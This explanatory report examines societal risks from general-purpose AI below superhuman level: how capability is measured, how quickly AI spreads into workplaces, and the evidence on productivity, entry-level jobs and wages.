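# Societal risks from general-purpose AI short of superhuman capability, and how governance can manage them

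## What "short of superhuman" means and which risks count as societal

General-purpose AI refers to AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task in many settings, unlike software built for a single job such as playing chess. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, also includes image and video generators, some robot controllers, and models that predict the structure of biological molecules, since scientists can adapt these models to many uses. Developers build general-purpose systems by training a network of simple computing units on very large collections of text, images or other data, rather than by writing out instructions by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes, and the variety of the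 data enables the finished system to do many kinds of task.

Used without a qualifier, "superhuman" describes a system that would outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program is superhuman only at chess. Any general-purpose AI that doesn't outperform the best humans this broadly is short of superhuman, even if it beats everyone at some tasks.

People hold three views on how much harm AI short of superhuman capability could do to a society and what governments can do about it. The first is that the harms are real but ordinary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes this "normal technology" view as expecting effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, at a pace to which societies can adapt. Others think the harm can be severe without superhuman AI, either because a few very strong abilities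 are enough to disrupt an economy or a power grid, or because harms that a society could survive one at a time may accumulate. A third group holds that the decisive danger begins only with superhuman AI, and some of them want to ban it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes close to this position, arguing that the development of the most capable general systems should be blocked and more controllable ones built instead.

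### Grading capability

Researchers mostly grade AI systems by comparing them with people. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale that many later authors use or argue with. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has many definitions, most close to "AI with the breadth of a human mind". The scale grades a system on performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

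| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A general system must reach the threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A narrow system must reach it only on its own task, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is narrow AI at level 4. The general systems of about 2024 had reached only level 1, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also find the division into "narrow" and "general" too crude, and they grade generality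 in five steps by the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Authors also disagree about where the top of the scale lies. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually everything. The groups they have in mind are tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. A system could outperform every individual human and still fall far short of this standard.

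Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. Their framework divides cognition into ten abilities, worth ten points each, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory on which most modern intelligence tests draw. A score of 100% means that the AI matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires parity across all ten abilities, so the systems of 2025 do not qualify as AGI however strong their best abilities are.

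Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, though it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the score with different kinds of average to show how much the imbalance between abilities matters. The ordinary mean of GPT-5's ten ability scores is 57%, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is zero because one of the ten is zero.

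Another drawback of the score for assessing societal harm is that it does not measure ability beyond that of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has the full ten points for mathematics, so a model that proves open conjectures could not score higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

The framework also does not yet help with the models of 2026. In August of that year, its website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI tracks newer models on an index that combines results from many tests. GPT-5 scores 150.0, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.5. These scores show steady improvement, but the index compares models with one another and does not measure how far any of them is from human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori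 and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats on each of ten faculties. So far, the researchers have published the method but no scores for real models.

### Jagged capability

All these scales face the same difficulty because the abilities of AI systems do not rise together. Researchers call this jagged capability, meaning that a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner says that AI models keep getting better but also keep failing, and that the things they fail at are "kind of confusing".

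Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest a way to measure it. For each task, take the model's result, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its z-scores, each capped at three in either direction so that one extreme result does not dominate. An index of zero means that the model is better or worse than people by the same margin everywhere.

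The worked example uses two tests. On a hard school mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. Together these give an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the next version, improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are weak evidence about a model as a whole, and the numbers are meant only as an illustration. But they show that a model's abilities can become more even as it improves, so jaggedness may not last.

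By late 2026, AI had become very capable in its strongest areas. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds the result that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux kernel code that human reviewers had gone over for years. These flaws let an ordinary user gain wider control of a machine, and AI drafted fixes for them.

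The same announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test and 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science test. OpenAI gives no human scores for the last two, so although the model often fails at these tasks, it is unclear whether a person would do better.

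### Does the label still fit?

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, does have a human baseline. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in May 2026. The gap between people and models looked wide and durable.

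It closed in about four months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model was tested with two different harnesses, the software around the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Which score is fair depends on the question. Comparing models requires equal conditions, but anyone assessing what harm or good a product can do should consider it with the harness people will actually use.

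The result started a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher score, while ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals. The consultancy Forrester partly agreed with OpenAI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* credits Astra with building its own tools and learning within a session, but notes that the model loses what it learned when the session ends and does not adapt to a colleague over months.

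Much of this is an argument about the word AGI, which usually means something near the level of the median or educated adult. Superhuman is a higher bar, and even Forrester says that Astra is not superintelligence. The label "short of superhuman" therefore still fits, but the reasons have changed. A year earlier, one could point to simple puzzles that any adult could solve and AI systems could not. The remaining gaps are in lasting memory, open-ended work and reliability over long professional tasks. Developers are already working around the memory gap, and OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work during long coding sessions. After ARC-AGI-3, it would be unwise to base a policy on any one of these gaps.

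For the same reason, this report covers a range of systems rather than a fixed level, from the chatbots of 2023 to a machine that outdoes the best humans at all but a handful of tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues picture a system's general level as a floor with spikes above it. They expect a system whose floor is still at "Emerging" to have little effect on society, whatever its best ability, because most harmful or useful projects also need some memory and planning. Once the floor is higher than that, they think a system with very uneven abilities could transform society long before AGI. Both claims are hypotheses that no measurements support yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises policymakers to watch for three abilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research) instead of waiting for AGI, because a system may threaten national security even if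 it cannot do everyday tasks such as folding clothes.

### Harm to a person and harm to a society

Societal risk is the chance of harm to a society's institutions, its economy or its population at large. If a chatbot gives one patient bad advice, the harm is individual, even if the patient dies. It becomes societal when the same fault reaches a great many people, or when hospitals can no longer work without the system. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more by late 2025. At that scale, a fault that hurt one user in a thousand would hurt at least 700,000 people. A single event can also cause societal harm if it takes down a power grid or a banking system.

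Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, such as inventing facts, writing faulty code, or, in the extreme case, operating outside anyone's control. They judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities to escape control in this way, but their evidence dates from before December 2025 and so predates GPT-6 Astra. Systemic risks come from wide deployment, and the ones they discuss are disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy, for example when people stop checking what a machine tells them.

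This grouping is by cause, not by size. One fraudulent phone call with a cloned voice is malicious use but hardly a societal risk, though a million such calls might be if people stopped trusting the telephone. Some cases also fall into two groups. When thousands of firms rely on one model and it fails, the failure is a malfunction, but it affects so many firms because the model is widely deployed. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, and has no separate section on the concentration of power.

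"Systemic risk" causes confusion because it has two meanings. For Bengio and colleagues, as in much research, it is a risk that results from the use of highly capable AI throughout society and the economy. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a risk tied to the most capable general-purpose models, which pose "risks of large-scale harm". If employers everywhere stopped hiring junior writers because of AI, that would be a systemic risk in the research sense, because the harm would come from many employers doing it rather than from any single model. If someone used one very capable model to help make a dangerous virus, researchers who follow the three groups would class this as malicious use, but under EU law it can be a systemic risk of that model.

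## How fast AI spreads from laboratories into working life

AI scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from below 1% to above 60% in about four months. Few workplaces change that quickly, and the delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it gives a society time to adapt. If AI took over a tenth of office work in thirty years, schools could change what they teach and many office workers could retire from their old jobs. If it took three years, there would be little time for either. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a board member of the European Central Bank (ECB), expects faster adoption to cause more friction for this reason.

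Governments face a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm. Waiting is less risky if AI spreads slowly, but this applies mainly to harms from widespread use, such as lost jobs. A criminal can use a new model the day it is released, even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it.

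### From invention to diffusion

The "normal technology" view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and deepens, and it may require new laws, habits and ways of running a firm. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next version of a language model is invention, and using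 it to power a better legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion comes when law firms start using the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their essay's argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI does most of its good and harm once people deploy it, and the stages after invention have their own speed limits.

One limit on how fast AI spreads is the danger of learning from real errors. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect data there for the next version. That loop has taken over two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, reads it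 as predicting that AI will progress only at the pace of such deployment cycles. The prediction is plausible where answers can be tested only in the real world. It fits mathematics and much of programming badly, because computers can check the results there, and AI has advanced very fast in both.

Tacit knowledge also limits how fast AI spreads. People in organisations know a great deal that nobody has written down, so developers may have to learn how the work is done sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy concerns keep organisations from sharing the data that would speed up this learning.

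In medicine and other areas where errors can do serious harm, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. In testing, its predictions could therefore rely partly on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, which would not be available for the patients it was meant to catch early.

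Faults like this are hard to find in complex models, which gives regulators and hospitals a reason to be cautious. The two researchers compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. But the sepsis case also supports their opponents, because hospitals deployed the tool before anyone had caught the fault.

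The slowest step in adopting AI may be reorganising work around it. Economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody could have planned these changes, so firms in many industries had to experiment to find out what worked.

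### The productivity arithmetic

Narayanan and Kapoor back their claim about speed with a short calculation. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most used it rarely, so only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours involved it. The effect on labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is roughly

gain = share of work hours with AI × share of time saved in those hours

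If AI saves a quarter of the time, the gain is between 0.125% and 0.875%.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses national surveys of working-age Americans, has newer inputs. In August 2026, workers spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 2.1% of all work hours. That is about 24 minutes saved for each hour of AI use, so the earlier figure of a quarter looks too low.

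| Inputs | Hours with AI | Time saved in those hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, low | 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| 2024, high | 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
| August 2026, same saving | 5.3% | 25% | 1.3% |
| August 2026, reported saving | 5.3% | 40% | 2.1% |

These are one-time rises in the level of productivity, not yearly growth rates. The table also exaggerates the change since 2024. The FRED Blog, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share for the third quarter of 2024 at 4.1%, already above the top of the essay's range. In that series, use grew by only about a third in two years, while the models improved greatly.

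The last row depends on people's own estimates of time saved. Users choose among answers that go up to "more than 4 additional hours", and non-users count as zero, according to the description of Bick, Blandin and Deming's data in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Workers may also spend the saved time resting or on less useful tasks. St. Louis Fed economists used a standard model of production to estimate that saving 1.6% of hours would raise productivity by 1.3%, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. At the same ratio, saving 2.1% of hours would raise it by about 1.7%.

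Even that would be large compared with the most cautious forecasts. Lane cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years. This measure also accounts for capital, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but if the self-reports are even half right, Acemoglu's estimate looks too low. At the other extreme, Lane cites a McKinsey study in which AI and other automation add as much as 3.4 percentage points every year, far more than the American surveys suggest.

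The ECB's estimate for the euro area is higher, with AI saving 3.8% of all working hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). ECB economists multiplied the median user's saving of three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time, by the 48.8% of workers who both use AI and save time with it. They warn against reading the result as a productivity gain.

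### Who uses AI, and for what

The share of euro area workers who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) puts weekly use at 44% and daily use at about 18%. In the United States, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partners that found only 28% weekly use. These figures don't show that Europe is ahead, because the ECB asks about AI of any kind, and Lane judges deployment to be significantly lower in Europe. Use is much lower in poorer regions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

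American use may also have stalled. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the tracker's May readings as 45.2% of workers using generative AI and 6.3% of work hours spent using it. By August these had fallen to 40.5% and 5.3%. Each survey covers roughly 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. Summer holidays or a change in who answers might, though, so one low reading is not enough to show that use has stalled.

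About 70% of euro area firms used AI in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant, according to another ECB study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). More than 80% of firms in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria used AI, compared with less than 65% in Italy and Ireland. Technology firms led, while construction, accommodation and transport lagged. Across all sectors, firms that used AI did not report significantly higher productivity than firms that didn't.

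The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes American adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, yet fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Some low rates arise because AI cannot do the work, such as drawing blood or driving a truck to a building site, while others reflect caution. A common measure of exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with) predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for compliance, where errors have serious consequences or the records are private.

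Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, use the phrase "deployment is not diffusion" to distinguish having access to AI from making real use of it. OpenAI made ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, available to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Most American doctors say they use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Figures for 2026 show more use than these older examples, but it still leans towards everyday tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in how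 much they collaborated or how much mental effort their work took.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) describes the spread of generative AI as ordinary, even boring. In his account, a few enthusiasts show what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The St. Louis Fed's data are consistent with his account, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. But the data also suggest that use will deepen as more people gain experience.

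### Why AI might spread faster this time

Critics of the essay mostly accept its history of electricity but doubt that AI will repeat it. Owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can work with a firm's existing software and documents and take instructions in plain language. Lane makes a milder version of this point, that firms already own the computers they need. The best example for the critics is software. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor cited the million or so lines of code around a social media recommendation system as evidence that better models do not remove the manual work of building products, but some companies now have agents write nearly all of their code.

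Critics add that earlier technologies did not improve this fast. A firm that rejects an AI tool as too weak may find it good enough a year later. Adoption in general also appears to have sped up. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, used a language model to assemble data on 37,000 technologies and found that the average lag from invention to adoption fell from about 50 years to about 5 over the industrial age. This finding seriously challenges the claim that nothing has changed since electrification, though it concerns the start of adoption more than the long reorganisation that followed.

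Competition may push firms to deploy AI before they are ready. In a randomised trial within the ECB's survey of firms, about 80% underestimated how many of their competitors used AI. Firms that were told about competitors' past investments raised their own planned investment by nearly two percentage points. The effect is small, and it concerns plans rather than reckless deployment. Still, many employers seem unprepared. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) reports a SurveyMonkey poll in which 29% of American workers used AI daily and 55% said their employer had no official policy on it.

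Narayanan and Kapoor answered several of these points in their September 2025 guide. They say AI seems to spread faster than it does because everyone gets each new ability at once and has to decide whether to use it. With the early internet, high prices and slow connections gave people years to learn. They think instant access removes one bottleneck but probably speeds diffusion only slightly. They also reject the popular comparison based on ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because that figure counts curious early users. A year later it had only doubled.

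They point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and rules on medical devices all discourage risky uses, such as doctors handing decisions to a chatbot. Their later work on agents stresses reliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their coauthors want developers to measure it separately because reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that fails one time in ten is much easier to use if a firm can tell in advance which cases it will get wrong.

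The deepest disagreement is over whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own spread. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot overcome them. This is convincing for obstacles such as legally required clinical trials, which no model can waive, however capable. It is less convincing for tacit knowledge, because an agent that sits in on meetings and reads a firm's correspondence might pick this up much faster than a software developer could.

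The guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" a break of that kind occurs.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are hard to test. They call their thesis "almost tautological" to those who share it, and say that a new breakthrough in capability should not make anyone more sceptical of it. Their forecast that AI will take decades to spread is easier to check. It would be in doubt if the share of work hours in which people use AI rose to, say, a third by 2030, or if AI quickly took over consequential tasks such as prescribing, without long trials or reorganisation. It would count against their critics if agents became reliable and cheap to run, yet that share stayed near 5% and few firms moved beyond light use.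 The record since 2024 favours Narayanan and Kapoor on pace, but most of it comes from chatbots and coding tools, and so far it provides little evidence about agents as capable as those of late 2026.

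## Loss of jobs and pressure on wages

A firm that uses AI for part of its work may need fewer people. It may also be able to charge less, win more customers and hire more people. To study which of these happens, economists often use a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo built to explain earlier automation, such as industrial robots.

### The task model

The model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a shirt company that needs design, knitting, accounting and sales. For each task, the company chooses between people, software and robots.

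Handing a task to AI can change the demand for labour in three ways. The displacement effect is that the firm no longer needs people for that task. The productivity effect is that the saving makes the firm's product cheaper, so it may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect is that AI may create new tasks that suit people better than machines, such as checking what the AI has written. Workers fare worst when a tool is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces as many people as a much cheaper one would but hardly lowers prices.

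The model also describes how workers and the owners of capital divide income. Suppose that preparing a tax return takes ten tasks and that a firm pays its staff $10 for each, so all $100 goes to labour. Software then takes over three of the tasks for $4 in total. A return now costs $74, of which staff receive $70, or 95%. If the lower price doubles the number of customers, the firm pays its staff $140 instead of $100, but their share is still 95%. If the firm has little competition and keeps charging $100, their share drops to 70%. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always lowers labour's share of income, even where it raises employment, and that new tasks for people always raise that share.

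New tasks have not always kept pace with automation. When the two economists applied the model to data on American industries, they found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, reinstatement had weakened, and productivity growth had slowed.

For the economy as a whole, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reduces the gain in total productivity to a product of two numbers:

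gain = affected tasks' share of output × average cost saving in those tasks

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, traces the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. One study classed about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, and Acemoglu took from another that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective. The affected tasks therefore make up 4.6% of output, and his estimate implies an average cost saving of a little over 14% on them.

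The essay mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so it omits gains from new products and faster scientific research. Its two inputs also date quickly, because both should rise as AI becomes cheaper and more capable. Doubling both would quadruple the gain.

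Goldman Sachs economists assume that AI will eventually raise labour productivity by 15%, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure, though the two measures of productivity differ. The formula would also produce a gain of that size if, for example, AI affected half of all output and cut costs there by 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the inputs.

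### When cheaper work creates jobs

How many people lose their jobs when productivity rises depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, e. This is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a product by 20%, that labour is the only cost, and that the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. The price falls to 0.8 of its old level. If e is constant, sales change to 0.8^(−e) times their old level. Each unit needs 0.8 times as much labour as before, so relative to its old level

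employment = 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1 − e)

| Elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −20% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | none |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

These assumptions favour workers. If labour made up half of the cost, the price would fall by 10%, and employment would rise only if the elasticity e exceeded 2.1. If the firm kept the saving as profit, the price would not change, and employment would fall by 20% whatever the value of e.

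Using two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found that automation at first created jobs, because cheaper goods attracted many more buyers. Once people had most of the cloth or steel they wanted, further gains in productivity reduced employment. Bessen notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that employment in these industries grew for more decades than it shrank.

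Software may still be in the early phase. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations, although developers are among the workers most exposed to AI. One would expect this if customers want much more software when it gets cheaper. Demand for debt collection seems less likely to grow that much.

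### The fall in entry-level employment

The clearest sign that people may be losing jobs to AI is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used anonymised records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

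Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The researchers did not find widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

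The November 2025 version of the study reported a relative fall of 16%, using a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The August 2026 revision uses the simpler comparison, which requires no modelling choices, so its 19% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 16%. On the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. A wave of layoffs would have increased departures. Base pay hardly adjusted.

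The researchers also divided people's requests to Anthropic's model Claude into those that replace human work and those that assist it. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace work. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher where people use AI to assist work. One possible reason is that AI is good at what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced staff also have tacit knowledge.

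The result weakens after controlling for education. Without controls, employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates in general. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

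The exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Why other studies find little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for similar damage in unemployment and found none. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Those months matter because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

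The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by almost two points but did not change the conclusion.

Both studies can be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop does not show up in the exposed occupation's employment figures or in the unemployment count. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it can miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

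A Danish study offers better evidence about cause because its data show who actually uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared. After two years, the average effect was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction.

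Small gains partly explain this. *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated an average time saving of 3%, little of which reached wages. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some also took on new tasks that AI had created, such as reviewing its output, as the task model predicts.

Employment of young workers also fell in exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is serious evidence that chatbots did not cause the early decline, but it is not conclusive. Firms that have not adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to replace them soon, or may lose customers to firms that have adopted it. Either would hide AI's effect in a comparison between the two groups. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long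 pieces of work on their own.

American data show no clear effect on overall employment either. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes one study, with data through 2024, in which exposed sectors added jobs. In another, exposed industries hired fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have started earlier.

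The results conflict partly because exposure to AI is different from use of it. *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity's review of 28 widely cited studies, objects that exposure scores treat a job as a list of separate tasks, and that studies based on them assume employers will replace anyone whose tasks AI can do. More than half of the 13 studies that found or predicted significant displacement had asked an AI model to judge what AI could do. Exposed occupations also tend to need a degree and often allow remote work, so a study may mistake the effect of either for the effect of AI.

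The timing also makes it hard to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. The Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Two studies that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. Firms usually cut hiring before they lay anyone off, and this hurts people looking for their first job most, whatever the cause. Remote work may have made it worse for them, since juniors learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home.

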